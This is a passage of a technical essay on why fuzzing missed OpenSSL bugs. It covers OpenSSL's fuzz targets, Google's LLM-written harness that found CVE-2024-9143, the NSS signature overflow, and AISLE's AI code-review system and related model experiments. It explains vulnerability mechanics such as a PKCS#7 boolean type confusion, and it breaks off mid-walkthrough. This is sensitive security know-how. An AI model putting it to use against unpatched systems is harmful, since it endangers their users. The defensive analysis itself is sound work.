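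In its first five months, OSS-Fuzz processed 10 trillion inputs a day and found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. By November 2024 it had helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities, according to Google (2024).

### Why CPU-hours are a poor measure

Suppose each input has the same probability *p* of triggering a bug, independently of the others. The chance that *n* inputs find it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

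The same calculation applies to fuzzing as to several people reading the same function, but *n* is now in the trillions. At 1,000 inputs a second, a million CPU-hours produce 3.6 trillion inputs.

| Probability per input (*p*) | Chance of finding the bug in 1 million CPU-hours | In 10 million CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 30% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 trillion | 0.4% | 3.5% |
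| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row applies to any function that the target never calls. More computing time doesn't help there, because no input can trigger a bug in code that doesn't run. For example, a year of fuzzing TLS connections doesn't raise the chance of finding a PKCS#12 bug unless the TLS target also opens PKCS#12 files.

The formula simplifies by treating *p* as constant. In a coverage-guided fuzzer, *p* changes as the corpus improves, and an input that was once almost impossible to generate can become fairly likely. But the corpus only affects which bytes the fuzzer sends to the target, so *p* stays at zero if the target never passes those bytes to the faulty function.

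Even where *p* is above zero, each further bug tends to take much more fuzzing to find than the last. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on nearly 300 programs, including OpenSSL. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. By their calculation, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the known vulnerabilities that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each fixed increase in the number of bugs found in a given time required exponentially more machines.

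If a program has one bug that a fuzzer triggers once in a million inputs, another once in ten million, a third once in a hundred million, and so on, the first million inputs will probably reveal the first bug. Finding each later bug takes about ten times as many inputs as the one before. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs in a month on 2.5 million. Once the company has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find five more in a month, and might find fewer.

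They calculated these figures by rescaling the times recorded in ordinary fuzzing runs and assumed that extra machines cooperate perfectly, so fuzzing would need more computing power in practice. Coverage growth slows in a similar way. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

A bug can survive millions of CPU-hours of fuzzing because the fuzzer never runs the faulty code, or because it runs the code but needs an extremely rare input to trigger the bug. The long survival shows that the bug was hard for a fuzzer to find only if the fuzzer ran the code. To tell whether it did, one has to look at the fuzz targets.

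### OpenSSL's fuzz targets

OpenSSL 3.6.0, released in 2025, had 30 fuzz targets, going by the files in Debian's copy. By mid-2026, the development version had 31. The only new target was for PKCS#12.

| Type of data | Targets in 3.6.0 (2025) | Change by mid-2026 | What the targets process |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | `cms`, since 2016 | None | Decodes a message and encodes it again, but doesn't verify or decrypt it |
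| PKCS#7 | None of its own, but `smime` dates from about 2023 | None | S/MIME email messages |
| PKCS#12 | None | `pkcs12` added | Decodes a file, checks its integrity and tries to decrypt it |
| Timestamps | None of its own | None | No dedicated target |
| Certificates | `x509`, `acert`, `crl`, `v3name` | None | Certificates, revocation lists and the names in certificates |
| TLS | `client`, `server`, and two for DTLS, a version of TLS for unreliable networks | None | Connections, including the checks on hashes |
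| QUIC | `quic-client`, `quic-server` and three for internal bookkeeping | None | Client and server connections, connection identifiers and reset tokens |

Decoding turns the bytes of a file into structures in memory. To check a signature or decrypt the contents, the application then calls other functions, which rely on those structures having the right form. A file can be valid ASN.1 and still contain a value that one of these functions handles badly.

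OpenSSL's fuzz target *cms.c* (2016) decodes the input with `d2i_CMS_bio`. If that works, it encodes the message again with `i2d_CMS_bio`, discards the output and frees the memory. It never calls a function that verifies a signature or decrypts a message. The 2026 version doesn't either, so CMS decryption still had no target of its own after the High-severity bug became public.

The PKCS#12 target, by OpenSSL (2026), goes much further. After decoding the file, it calls `PKCS12_verify_mac`, which checks that nobody has altered the contents, and then `PKCS12_parse`, which extracts the private key and certificates. It calls each function twice, once with no password and once with an empty one. The target's source file is only about 70 lines long, including the copyright notice, so great technical difficulty does not explain why no such target existed before 2026.

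OpenSSL also has three general targets, `asn1`, `asn1parse` and `decoder`, which can exercise basic decoding of formats that have no target of their own. Testing timestamp verification, however, requires a target that calls the verification function.

Fuzzing TLS posed a different problem. When two computers set up a TLS connection, they exchange random numbers and later check hashes that depend on them. If those numbers changed on each run, a saved input would contain the wrong hash and fail. OpenSSL's developers made the numbers predictable during fuzzing, so they could leave the hash checks on and save inputs that pass them. They also collect inputs from several builds, including a 32-bit one. They put more work into TLS than into the file formats, much as the auditors did.

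The outside auditors also improved the fuzzing. According to OpenSSL's file history, Max Ammann of Trail of Bits wrote the `provider` target, which joined the others by 2024. The `quic-server` target came later. It was not in the file history at the end of 2024, but it is in version 3.6.0.

Some counts of OpenSSL's fuzzing targets are far higher than 30. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, an article by the company's security researchers, gives 139. This is probably because OSS-Fuzz builds the same targets separately for each release branch. OpenSSL's staff updated the list of versions in Google's *OSS-Fuzz* repository in September 2026, after support for 3.0 ended. If each branch is counted separately, 139 is the number of builds and greatly overstates the range of code they test.

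Coverage figures would be a better guide than the number of targets. GitHub reports coverage of 93% for the compression library bzip2, around 60% for the PDF library Poppler and 19% for GStreamer, which plays video and audio. For OpenSSL, it gives the number of fuzzers but not the coverage. Even if it did, OpenSSL's overall coverage could be high while PKCS#12 decryption had none.

### The 2024 bug that existing targets could not reach

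The clearest example of a missing fuzz target in OpenSSL is CVE-2024-9143, a bug in the code for elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects used in many keys and signatures. Google found it with the help of a language model more than a year before AISLE's January bugs became public.

Some elliptic curves use arithmetic on polynomials whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. When a result becomes too large, the program divides it by a fixed "field polynomial" and keeps the remainder. OpenSSL represents this polynomial as a list of exponents. For example, it stores

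x^163 + x^7 + x^6 + x^3 + 1

as 163, 7, 6, 3, 0. The final 0 stands for the constant term, 1, and the division code uses it to recognize the end of the list.

A valid field polynomial always has a constant term, because without one it is divisible by x and can't define a field. OpenSSL didn't check for this term when a program supplied its own polynomial. The code went through a list of the polynomial's exponents until it reached 0, the exponent of the constant term. If that term was missing, the code continued past the end of the list and read or wrote memory outside its arrays.

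OpenSSL's maintainers rated the bug Low in their advisory. They could not easily rule out that an attacker could use it to run code, but they knew of no protocol in which an attacker could supply such a polynomial. Protocols either allow only standard curves or, as with certificates, use an encoding that can't express the invalid value. The bug affected branches as far back as 1.0.2.

OpenSSL's certificate fuzzing targets could not have produced the bad polynomial however long they ran, because a certificate cannot represent it. Finding the bug required a target that called the elliptic curve functions directly with unusual values.

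Google started using language models to write fuzz targets in 2023. Its system gives the model information about a project's functions and data types, prompts it for a target, and returns any compilation errors for it to correct. By late 2024 the system could also run the target, fix obvious mistakes and examine the crashes. SC Media identifies the model as code-bison, an early Google model for programming. After the model had written the target, the fuzzer and a sanitizer detected the fault as usual.

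Google reported the bug on 16 September 2024, and OpenSSL published a fix by Viktor Dukhovni a month later. Google said the bug had probably existed for two decades and that existing human-written fuzz targets could not have found it. A human could presumably have written a suitable target, but nobody had in about eight years of fuzzing OpenSSL.

The same method found 25 other vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects, which had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. It added over 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

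Another of Google's finds shows that coverage isn't enough either. Humans had already written a fuzz target for a function in cJSON, a library for reading JSON, but a target written by the model found a new vulnerability in that function. Google explained that a function can behave differently with different settings, and that line coverage doesn't distinguish between those settings.

### A simple overflow in a well-tested library

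The best-documented failure of fuzzing in a similar library happened in NSS, which Mozilla maintains. Ormandy (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, found a buffer overflow in the code that verifies signatures and published a detailed account of why nobody had found it earlier.

NSS reserved 2,048 bytes for a signature and copied the signature into that space without checking that it fitted. The space was inside a larger structure that also held a pointer to a table of functions. A long signature could overwrite that pointer, which NSS then used immediately. Ormandy needed only three commands with OpenSSL's command-line tool to create a certificate that crashed the program.

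The original code dated from 2003 and became exploitable in 2012. Mozilla's developers repeated the mistake when they added another type of signature in 2017. Mozilla (2021) rated the vulnerability critical. Firefox was not affected, but email programs and PDF viewers that used NSS to check signatures were at risk.

Mozilla had taken fuzzing seriously. NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz, Mozilla ran its own fuzzers too, and it compiled a version with AddressSanitizer every night. A commercial code analysis tool had also monitored NSS since 2008 or earlier. The relevant code had good test coverage, the corpus contained relevant inputs, and AddressSanitizer could easily have detected the overflow. Ormandy identified three mistakes in how the developers had set up their fuzzing:

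- **They tested each component separately.** One target decoded ASN.1 objects and then threw them away. It might have produced a public key that could trigger the overflow, but it never used the key to verify a signature.
- **They limited inputs to 10,000 bytes.** NSS itself has no such limit.
- **They combined the coverage of all targets.** The TLS targets ran the verification code, so it appeared well tested. But those targets always used the same built-in certificates, so the fuzzer could never change the signature.

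The size limit was probably the least important of the three mistakes, because Ormandy's demonstration needed a key and signature of about 2,076 bytes each, which would fit in a file of under 10,000 bytes. The other two mistakes were that one target could change the certificate but didn't verify it, and another only verified a certificate that stayed the same. Neither target could trigger the bug, but their combined coverage suggested that fuzzing had tested the whole process.

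OpenSSL's CMS target has the first of these weaknesses, because it decodes a message and then discards it. NSS also shows that a bug can survive long fuzzing and high coverage without being subtle. Ormandy found the overflow with a new experimental fuzzer, but said he saw no reason why "even rudimentary fuzzing techniques" couldn't have found it.

### Rare values, large inputs and neglected targets

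Even with more targets, a fuzzer can run a line of code many times and miss a bug in it. GitHub's article describes a web server function that a fuzzer had run 1,910 times without finding an obvious division by zero. The error occurred only when a padding value was exactly 4,312. A coverage report would show the line as tested, although the fuzzer had never tried that value. If the value were a random 32-bit number, 1,910 attempts would have less than a one in two million chance of hitting it. GitHub recommends rewarding the fuzzer for trying new ranges of important values as well as for reaching new code.

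Some failures depend on the order in which functions run. A normal fuzzer records which branches an input reached, but not the route it took between them. It may therefore discard an input that would have put the program in an unusual state. Other failures need an input too large or a run too long for normal fuzzing:

- AFL limits inputs to 1 MB by default, but a bug in the XML library libxml2 needed more than 2 GB.
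- Fuzzers commonly allow only 1 to 10 milliseconds per run, whereas an attack on Poppler took 12 hours because it had to increase a counter about four billion times.

One of the January bugs in OpenSSL appears only with inputs above 16 MB, so fuzzers at normal settings would not reach it either.

The projects in GitHub's article also had more ordinary problems. The researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which OSS-Fuzz had tested for seven years with only two active fuzzers. In Exiv2, which handles photo metadata, people had concentrated on the code that reads files and neglected the code that writes them. Some projects had failed to compile on OSS-Fuzz, so it wasn't testing them, though their developers could assume it was.

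Targets can also become less useful as the program changes. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) examined this across OSS-Fuzz. Many old targets still found bugs, but actively maintained ones reached more code and found more bugs. Coverage could fall without anyone noticing. The study recommends reviewing targets after major new versions, new features and changes to how a program checks its input. According to OpenSSL's own instructions, developers also have to update the corpus when the TLS client or server changes what it sends by default.

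*SoK* (2026), a survey of the parts of web browsers that attackers can reach, found fuzz targets that were too simple for the code they were supposed to test. All fuzzers for PDFium, Chrome's PDF reader, shared a setup that left out the bodies of a set of functions that Chrome fills in, so a whole layer of PDFium had poor coverage. Several other components with many past bugs had no dedicated target. The survey describes writing a target as a one-time effort, but the study of degradation suggests that targets also need some maintenance.

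New targets have exposed more faults in OpenSSL. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents write targets, run them and examine the results. It lists at least six OpenSSL faults, including two NULL pointer dereferences, that OSS-Fuzz, Google's earlier target-writing system and three similar tools had all missed. Five of the six have public issue numbers, so they may well be ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. They still show that OpenSSL's existing targets had missed faults that fuzzing could reach.

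### Whether better targets would have been enough

These results support an objection to AISLE's claims. Many of the January bugs may have survived because OpenSSL had poor fuzz targets, and fuzzing with better targets might have found them without AI code review.

A fuzzer could have recognized the failure in ten of the twelve bugs if it had produced the right input. Nine involve a write outside a buffer, a NULL or invalid pointer, or type confusion, all of which can crash a program or trigger a sanitizer. The tenth uses too much memory, which a fuzzer can detect with a memory limit.

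The case is strongest for PKCS#12. AISLE's *CVE-2025-11187* explains that an attacker can reach the Moderate-severity bug through `PKCS12_parse`, which the 2026 fuzz target calls. Julia's *JLSEC 2026 265* (2026), a notice for users of the Julia programming language, confirms that the 1999 bug, CVE-2025-69421, is a crash on a malformed PKCS#12 file. A fuzzer that repeatedly opened malformed PKCS#12 files would have had some chance of finding both, but OpenSSL had no dedicated target for this before 2026.

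Calling the right function makes *p* greater than zero, but how much greater is harder to judge. It could still be tiny if the file needs an unusual combination of valid fields. Good seeds would help a great deal. For the Moderate bug, a developer could supply a file that already used the newer integrity check in which the bug occurs, and let the fuzzer change its parameters. That seed is easy to choose now that the bug is known, but in 2024 a developer would have had to know that the new feature needed its own test.

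CMS shows that having a fuzz target is not enough. OpenSSL had fuzzed CMS since 2016, including the whole period in which the High-severity bug existed, but the target stopped after decoding. Someone had to notice that gap and extend the target to decryption, which also requires a suitable key or a way around the need for one. Google began using language models for this type of work in 2023. Better fuzzing and AI are therefore not strict alternatives, though writing a target is a much easier task for a model than finding the bug by reading the code.

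The reply is weakest for the last two bugs, in OCB encryption and the `openssl dgst` command. Both produce a wrong result without misusing memory, so a fuzz target that ran the faulty code with the right input would have reported nothing unless it also compared the output with a correct answer.

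## How AISLE searched OpenSSL and what it has disclosed

AISLE's system uses language models to analyse source code. It doesn't need a fuzz target that reaches the faulty function or a crash that reveals the fault, so in principle it can find bugs like the ones in OCB and `openssl dgst`. AISLE has published only an outline of how the system works, and almost everything the public knows about it comes from the company.

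### The system as AISLE describes it

Ondrej Vlcek, Jaya Baloo and Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, which works from San Francisco and Prague. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, Fort wrote that no reliable benchmark was hard enough to test their system. They searched real, well-protected software instead and let its maintainers judge the results.

That post and a later one, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, describe a sequence of tasks:

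1. Scanning a large code base to pick out functions worth a closer look.
2. Analysing those functions for faults.
3. Triage, which means separating real faults from false alarms and judging how serious they are.
4. Building an exploit, an attack that uses the fault, where this is necessary and possible.
5. Writing a patch.
6. Checking that the patch works.

According to Fort, people choose the targets and oversee and improve the system, but they don't look for vulnerabilities. For prominent projects, AISLE's staff also review the reports and fixes before sending them, though he says this rarely changes anything. In a press release, AISLE (2026) said AI discovered all twelve of the January bugs and its research team validated them. AISLE hasn't said how long the validation took, and it could have been anything from a quick look to days of work.

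OpenSSL's advisories credit individual AISLE researchers. Fort explained in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that when an advisory credits one of them with developing a fix, AISLE's AI system generated the patch and the maintainers accepted it with few or no changes.

In reply to a reader, Fort said AISLE had found the twelve bugs without formal methods, which are techniques for proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. He said it had added some since.

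### From August 2025 to January 2026

AISLE began searching OpenSSL in August 2025. According to *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (Fort, 2025), AISLE's AI system found three vulnerabilities between 9 and 16 August, and AISLE reported each within hours. OpenSSL assigned CVEs on 20 August and published fixes for seven release branches on 30 September. Only one other OpenSSL vulnerability had received a 2025 CVE by then.

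The three bugs had little in common. One was a memory error from 2009 in the code for password-protected CMS messages (CVE-2025-9230), and the other two were newer.

CVE-2025-9231 was a timing leak in OpenSSL's code for SM2 digital signatures on 64-bit ARM processors. To create a signature, OpenSSL calculated the inverse of a number that depended on secret data. A fast version of the code did this in a loop that kept halving and subtracting until it reached 1. The number of steps, and therefore the time taken, depended on the secret. Someone who timed many signatures precisely enough might be able to work out the private key. The signatures were correct. The leak had been there for about two years, and OpenSSL fixed it by switching to a calculation that always takes the same time.

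CVE-2025-9232 was caused by a missing zero byte in OpenSSL's handling of the `no_proxy` setting, which lists the servers that a program should contact directly instead of through a proxy. If a web address contained an IPv6 address in square brackets, OpenSSL copied the IPv6 address without the brackets but left out the zero byte that marks the end of a string in C. A later search then read past the end of the buffer, which could crash the program. The bug was about a year old, and OpenSSL used AISLE's one-line fix, `host[sl] = '\0'`, as proposed.

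OpenSSL rated the first two bugs Moderate and the third Low. The January release brought AISLE's total to fifteen vulnerabilities: one High, three Moderate and eleven Low. The maintainers adopted patches from AISLE for five of the twelve January bugs.

AISLE also counts six faults that OpenSSL fixed before the code appeared in any release. These never received CVEs. Fort's own list names four:

- a double-free, where a program releases the same memory twice, in code that checks whether a certificate has been revoked
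- a similar memory error in RSA encryption
- a crash in a function that sends several network messages at once
- a command that didn't always restrict who could read a new private key file

OpenSSL's developers now use the system themselves when they review proposed changes. Mráz, for example, used it to examine the code for a new cipher. According to Fort's February post for AISLE, it flagged six possible problems, including a write outside a buffer.

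### Reading code compared with fuzzing and static analysis

Unlike fuzzing, static analysis examines a program's source code without running it. A conventional static analyser applies rules people have written. One rule might require the program to check a pointer before using it if the function that supplied it can return NULL. Another might tell the analyser to treat all data from outside the program as untrusted, follow it from variable to variable, and warn if it reaches a dangerous operation unchecked.

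Unlike a fuzzer, the analyser can examine code that no test has run, and it applies the same rule to every file. But it finds only the kinds of fault that its rules describe. It also has to approximate wherever it can't work out exactly what a program will do, which leads to false alarms or missed bugs.

Fort illustrates the problem with an example from a standard set of security exercises. A short program makes a list of three items: the word "safe", some text from the user, and the word "moresafe". It deletes the first item and puts the second remaining item, "moresafe", into a database query. The user's text never reaches the query, but an analyser that treats the whole list as untrusted because one item came from the user will falsely report a vulnerability.

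A language model receives code as text, including names and comments, and can take the code's purpose into account. The SM2 bug shows why this could help. No line in the loop misuses memory or gives a wrong answer, so a fuzzer with a sanitizer would have reported nothing. To recognize the fault, a reader has to know that code handling a private key should take the same time whatever the key is. Someone could write a rule to check for this, but they would have to specify which values are secret.

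The `no_proxy` bug, by contrast, involves `strncpy`, a copying function well known for sometimes leaving out the zero that ends a string, and a rule could look for that. A fuzzer could also have found the bug, but only with a target that both set `no_proxy` and supplied an address. AISLE says that static analysis struggles with complex logic errors and timing problems. This fits the SM2 bug, but many of AISLE's other finds are missing checks that rules can describe.

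Models also make mistakes that a rule-based tool would not. When Fort gave the list exercise to more than 25 models, many, including some large and expensive ones, wrongly reported that the user's text reached the query. Unlike a fuzzer crash, which proves that something went wrong, a model's report is unproven until someone checks it, so a system like AISLE's depends heavily on triage.

### What AISLE has not disclosed

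AISLE hasn't published the names of the models it used for the OpenSSL search, what the search cost, how many false reports it produced, or how much of the code it covered.

AISLE has described the models it used only in general terms. Fort wrote in April 2026 that the company had used "a range of models", including Anthropic's, and had achieved its best results with other companies' models. In its account of OpenSSL's April release, AISLE said that it chose different models for scanning, analysis and triage. Fort's later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, calls the models widely available, but none of these accounts identifies a version.

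The connection some accounts make between the OpenSSL bugs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is doubtful. One reader's comment on *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, by Schneier (2026), for example, credits "AISLE and Claude Opus 4.6". Anthropic announced in February that this model had helped find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open source software, and Fort replied that all of AISLE's results predated the announcement. AISLE filed the last of its twelve reports on 8 January.

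The missing number of false reports matters more because it would show how much of the work the system did. The system did most of it if AISLE's staff had to check 30 candidates to find fifteen vulnerabilities, but people did much of it if they had to check 3,000. AISLE calls its search "systematic", but without knowing which files the system examined and how often, nobody can use the fifteen bugs to estimate how many remain. Fort acknowledged that the true number of vulnerabilities in OpenSSL is unknown.

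### Useful reports and a flood of bad ones at curl

The download tool curl is an example of how false reports can harm a project. Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator and lead developer, complained in July 2025 about worthless AI-generated reports, or "slop". They made up about 20% of submissions to curl's bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities. Only about 5% of all submissions in 2025 described a real vulnerability. The bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities since 2019, but on 26 January 2026, the day before OpenSSL's release, Stenberg announced that it would end.

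During the same period, Stenberg received useful reports from AISLE, which at first used the pseudonym "Giant Anteater". AISLE found five curl vulnerabilities that received CVEs, including three of the six fixed in version 8.18.0. It also privately sent the security team over 30 other issues, most of which Fort says were valid. In his review of 2025, Stenberg credited AI analysers, mainly AISLE's and ZeroPath's, with several hundred bug fixes.

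The same small team had to handle AI reports that were mostly worthless and others that were mostly right. AISLE's were more reliable, probably because it checked its findings before sending them. Even good reports take time, though, because a maintainer still has to confirm the fault, review the patch and prepare a release. Fort worries that maintainers could burn out if valid reports increase but the number of people handling them doesn't.

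### Experiments on the model and the system around it

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Fort responded that the system around a model matters more than the model. He and others then tested cheaper models on two bugs from Anthropic's announcement. These experiments are the best public evidence on how much the model and the system each contribute, though they don't show what AISLE did with OpenSSL.

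The easier bug was in the FreeBSD operating system, where a function copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a 128-byte buffer that already held 32 bytes. The harder one was in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the protocol that delivers data in order. Understanding it requires noticing that the code doesn't check a lower limit, seeing that very large sequence numbers can wrap around and satisfy two contradictory tests, and realizing that the program then writes through a NULL pointer.

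Fort first gave eight inexpensive models only the faulty function and some context. All eight found the FreeBSD overflow. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD bug, a second came close, and another called the code safe.

A reader then found that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the corrected FreeBSD function. Fort repeated this test with more models, running six of them three times on each version. They found the bug in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected one. Many of these false reports relied on the length being negative, which was impossible for that type of number.

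A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* took this as a sign of very poor accuracy. The problem would be much worse in a whole library, where almost every function is sound. If one function in a thousand were faulty and the models wrongly flagged two thirds of the rest, they would produce about 666 false alarms for each real bug. The actual false alarm rate would probably be lower, since code that has just been fixed looks unusually suspicious, but somebody would still have to sort the results.

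Critics also objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by choosing the function. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester and bug hunter, points out that his OpenBSD prompt told the models to consider wraparound, which was a valuable hint. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), researchers gave models the same function with a plainer prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 explained the wraparound in one of eight attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in none.

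Fort's second experiment removed the choice of function. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes nano-analyzer, a program of about 1,700 lines that examines every file in a code base separately:

1. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, covering where outside data enters, which buffers have a fixed size and which values could be NULL.
2. A second request uses the briefing and some worked examples to look for vulnerabilities.
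3. Further requests try to refute each finding over several rounds, with the ability to search the rest of the code, and a final one decides.

The program can't run code or plan its own investigation. Fort tested it with six models on the file containing the FreeBSD bug. Five found the bug in at least two of three runs, and the sixth found it once. Only one of the 18 runs on the corrected file produced the false alarm, a far better result than in the first experiment, although only three of the models were in both tests on corrected code.

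Fort then ran nano-analyzer on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using OpenAI's smallest current model. The scan took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the program's own checks, and he examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. Model fees for all of that weekend's experiments came to less than $100.

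The results on OpenSSL were weaker. Fort tried the program on AISLE's fifteen vulnerabilities, and it reliably detected only a handful. He published results for the one the models found most consistently, CVE-2025-11187. GPT-5.4 detected it in all three runs, three open models in two of three, and OpenAI's two smaller models in one of three. He expected this simple approach to miss most of the fifteen.

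Running a weak model repeatedly can help, for the same reason that more fuzzing can. But the extra runs also produce more false alarms, and they don't help if the model can't recognize the bug at all.

Two other companies tested models on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD bugs. Semgrep asked models to find the vulnerability in a whole file, then in the faulty function alone. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, a model divided the file into sections, and separate agents then examined each section with access to the rest of the code. The table compares the two models both companies used.

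| Test | FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, whole file | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep, faulty function only | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Vidoc Security, file in sections | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

*For Semgrep, a success means that the model's main finding was the right function and included a key part of the explanation (for OpenBSD, at least two of the three steps).*

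Opus 4.6 never reported the OpenBSD bug as its main finding when given the whole file, but found it every time when it worked through the file in sections. Since the model was the same, much of the difference must have come from how the system presented the code. The model matters too, because GPT-5.4 failed all three times with the same method.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates the gap. Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight whole-file attempts on FreeBSD, but only after reporting something else. Both companies told the models which file to examine, and Vidoc Security gives no count of false alarms in the other sections. Both companies sell security tools, as AISLE does.

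There is also evidence that a stronger model helps. The same essay on Mythos cites tests by the security company XBOW in which Mythos was substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible vulnerabilities, especially from source code. On curl, however, Mythos found only one low-severity vulnerability, whereas earlier AI tools, including AISLE's, had found a dozen or more. Stenberg conceded that the earlier ones may have been easier to find. Tools that search a project first have an advantage, so it is hard to rank tools by the number of bugs they find in the same project.

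The experiments make it plausible that AISLE found the OpenSSL bugs with ordinary models and a well-designed system. They don't show how much of the success came from the models, the system, or the people who built and supervised it.

### AISLE's claim about manual review and the objections to it

AISLE concluded from the January release that manual review "faces significant limits, even in mature, heavily audited codebases." It argued that people have limited time and attention to review so much code, while an AI system can run continuously and examine cases that would take reviewers months. It added that AI can't replace human expertise, because OpenSSL's maintainers had to confirm the findings and develop sound fixes.

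Mráz, an OpenSSL maintainer, praised the quality of AISLE's reports and its cooperation during the repairs, and Matt Caswell, the OpenSSL Foundation's executive director, made a similar statement. Neither endorsed AISLE's conclusion about manual review. The Foundation, which has seven engineers, later adopted the tool, and AISLE published further praise from both men as a customer story. That praise deserves some weight because they know the code and use the tool, but the Foundation was taking part in AISLE's marketing.

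The well-known security writer Bruce Schneier said the results showed that AI was changing cybersecurity faster than expected. The essay on Mythos reports, citing LinkedIn, that he advises AISLE, which would make him less independent too.

Ten of the twelve bugs were Low severity, so calling them all narrow escapes would overstate the danger. Their low severity is a weaker objection to the claim about manual review, because a missing check that nobody reported for 26 years is still an oversight, even if it can only crash a program. But it may help explain the oversight, since auditors had good reason to spend their limited time elsewhere.

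AISLE also has a commercial interest in the story. On 15 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere announced that it intended to buy AISLE. BNN Bloomberg's *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026) reported that Cohere had signed a letter of intent. Cohere announced on 13 November that it had completed the purchase, and made Fort its vice president for AI security. OpenSSL confirmed and published the bugs, so AISLE's commercial interest doesn't cast doubt on them, but the public has only AISLE's word that humans contributed little to finding them.

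A reader of Schneier's blog also argued that security depends on the vulnerabilities that remain, and a list of those found doesn't show how many are left. An attacker needs only one that the defenders missed. This limits what AISLE can claim about making OpenSSL safer, but doesn't affect whether its system found bugs that people had not.

The most serious weakness is that there was no control group. To compare AI with human review, someone would have to give skilled people the same files and a similar budget, ask them to look for vulnerabilities without AI, and count what each side found and missed. Nobody has done this for OpenSSL. The audits are a poor substitute because they mostly left out PKCS#7, PKCS#12 and CMS, where many of the bugs were. The available comparison is therefore between AISLE's determined search of the whole library and decades in which few people had a reason to search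 those parts. A researcher at another company independently reported one of the twelve bugs, so others were able to find at least that one.

OpenSSL may also be an unusually favourable target. Commenters on Fort's January post argued that its code is in poor condition, and one cited a claim that none of the twelve bugs affected BoringSSL, Google's fork. Another replied that poor code suits a language model, which doesn't get bored or frustrated and can read a great deal of it cheaply. But by early 2026 AISLE had received over 100 CVEs in more than 30 projects, including the Linux kernel, Chromium and Firefox.

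## Missing type and NULL checks inherited from the 1990s

Four of the twelve January bugs are missing checks in code that reads signed messages, timestamps and PKCS#12 files. OpenSSL doesn't check a value's type in CVE-2026-22796, CVE-2026-22795 and CVE-2025-69420, and doesn't check whether a value is NULL in CVE-2025-69421. An attacker can use a malformed file to crash an affected program, but can't steal data or run code. The OpenSSL project rated all four bugs Low severity.

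The faults are simple, and no repair changed more than ten lines in any one file. OpenSSL's developers had fixed the same mistakes in other functions several times without finding these four.

### How OpenSSL stores a value of any type

Most fields in an ASN.1 format have a fixed type. For example, a certificate's serial number must be an integer, and the decoder rejects a file with any other type there. For fields that can hold any type, OpenSSL uses the ASN1_TYPE structure. According to OpenBSD's *ASN1_TYPE_new* manual page, the function that creates this structure first appeared in SSLeay 0.5.1, so the structure is older than OpenSSL.

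In simplified form, it looks like this:

```c
struct ASN1_TYPE {
    int type;                        /* the tag */
    union {
        int          boolean;        /* the value itself */
        ASN1_STRING *octet_string;   /* an address */
        ASN1_STRING *bmpstring;      /* an address */
        ASN1_STRING *sequence;       /* an address */
    } value;
};
```

The members of a union share the same memory, so code can read a stored "true" back as the address 255. Because the C compiler accepts this, the programmer has to remember to check `type` first.

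Most type mix-ups are harmless. Integers, text and byte strings all use the same string structure under different names, which BoringSSL's developers call aliases. Code that expects a byte string but gets an integer therefore still reads valid memory. A boolean causes a crash because the union holds its value instead of an address.

### A malformed PKCS#7 message, step by step

A signed PKCS#7 message can include signed attributes, such as the time of signing. If it does, the signature covers the attributes instead of the content, and an attribute called messageDigest holds a hash of the content. The recipient's software has to check both the signature and the hash.

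The hash should be an OCTET STRING, ASN.1's name for a string of bytes. But different attributes need different types, so the format allows an attribute's value to be of any type. An encoded SHA-256 hash normally begins with the bytes 04 20, the tag for an OCTET STRING and a length of 32. An attacker can replace the whole encoded value with 01 01 FF, which encodes the boolean "true".

LibreSSL, a fork of OpenSSL that the developers of OpenBSD started after Heartbleed, has kept much of the original code. Its version of Young's *pk7_doit.c* (2024) shows the sequence of calls. In OpenSSL before the fix, the malformed message would have had this effect:

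1. The application decodes the message. The decoder accepts the boolean, because the format allows any type there, and stores the tag and the value 255 in an ASN1_TYPE.
2. The application asks OpenSSL to verify the message. `PKCS7_dataVerify` finds the signer's certificate and checks whether it is trusted.
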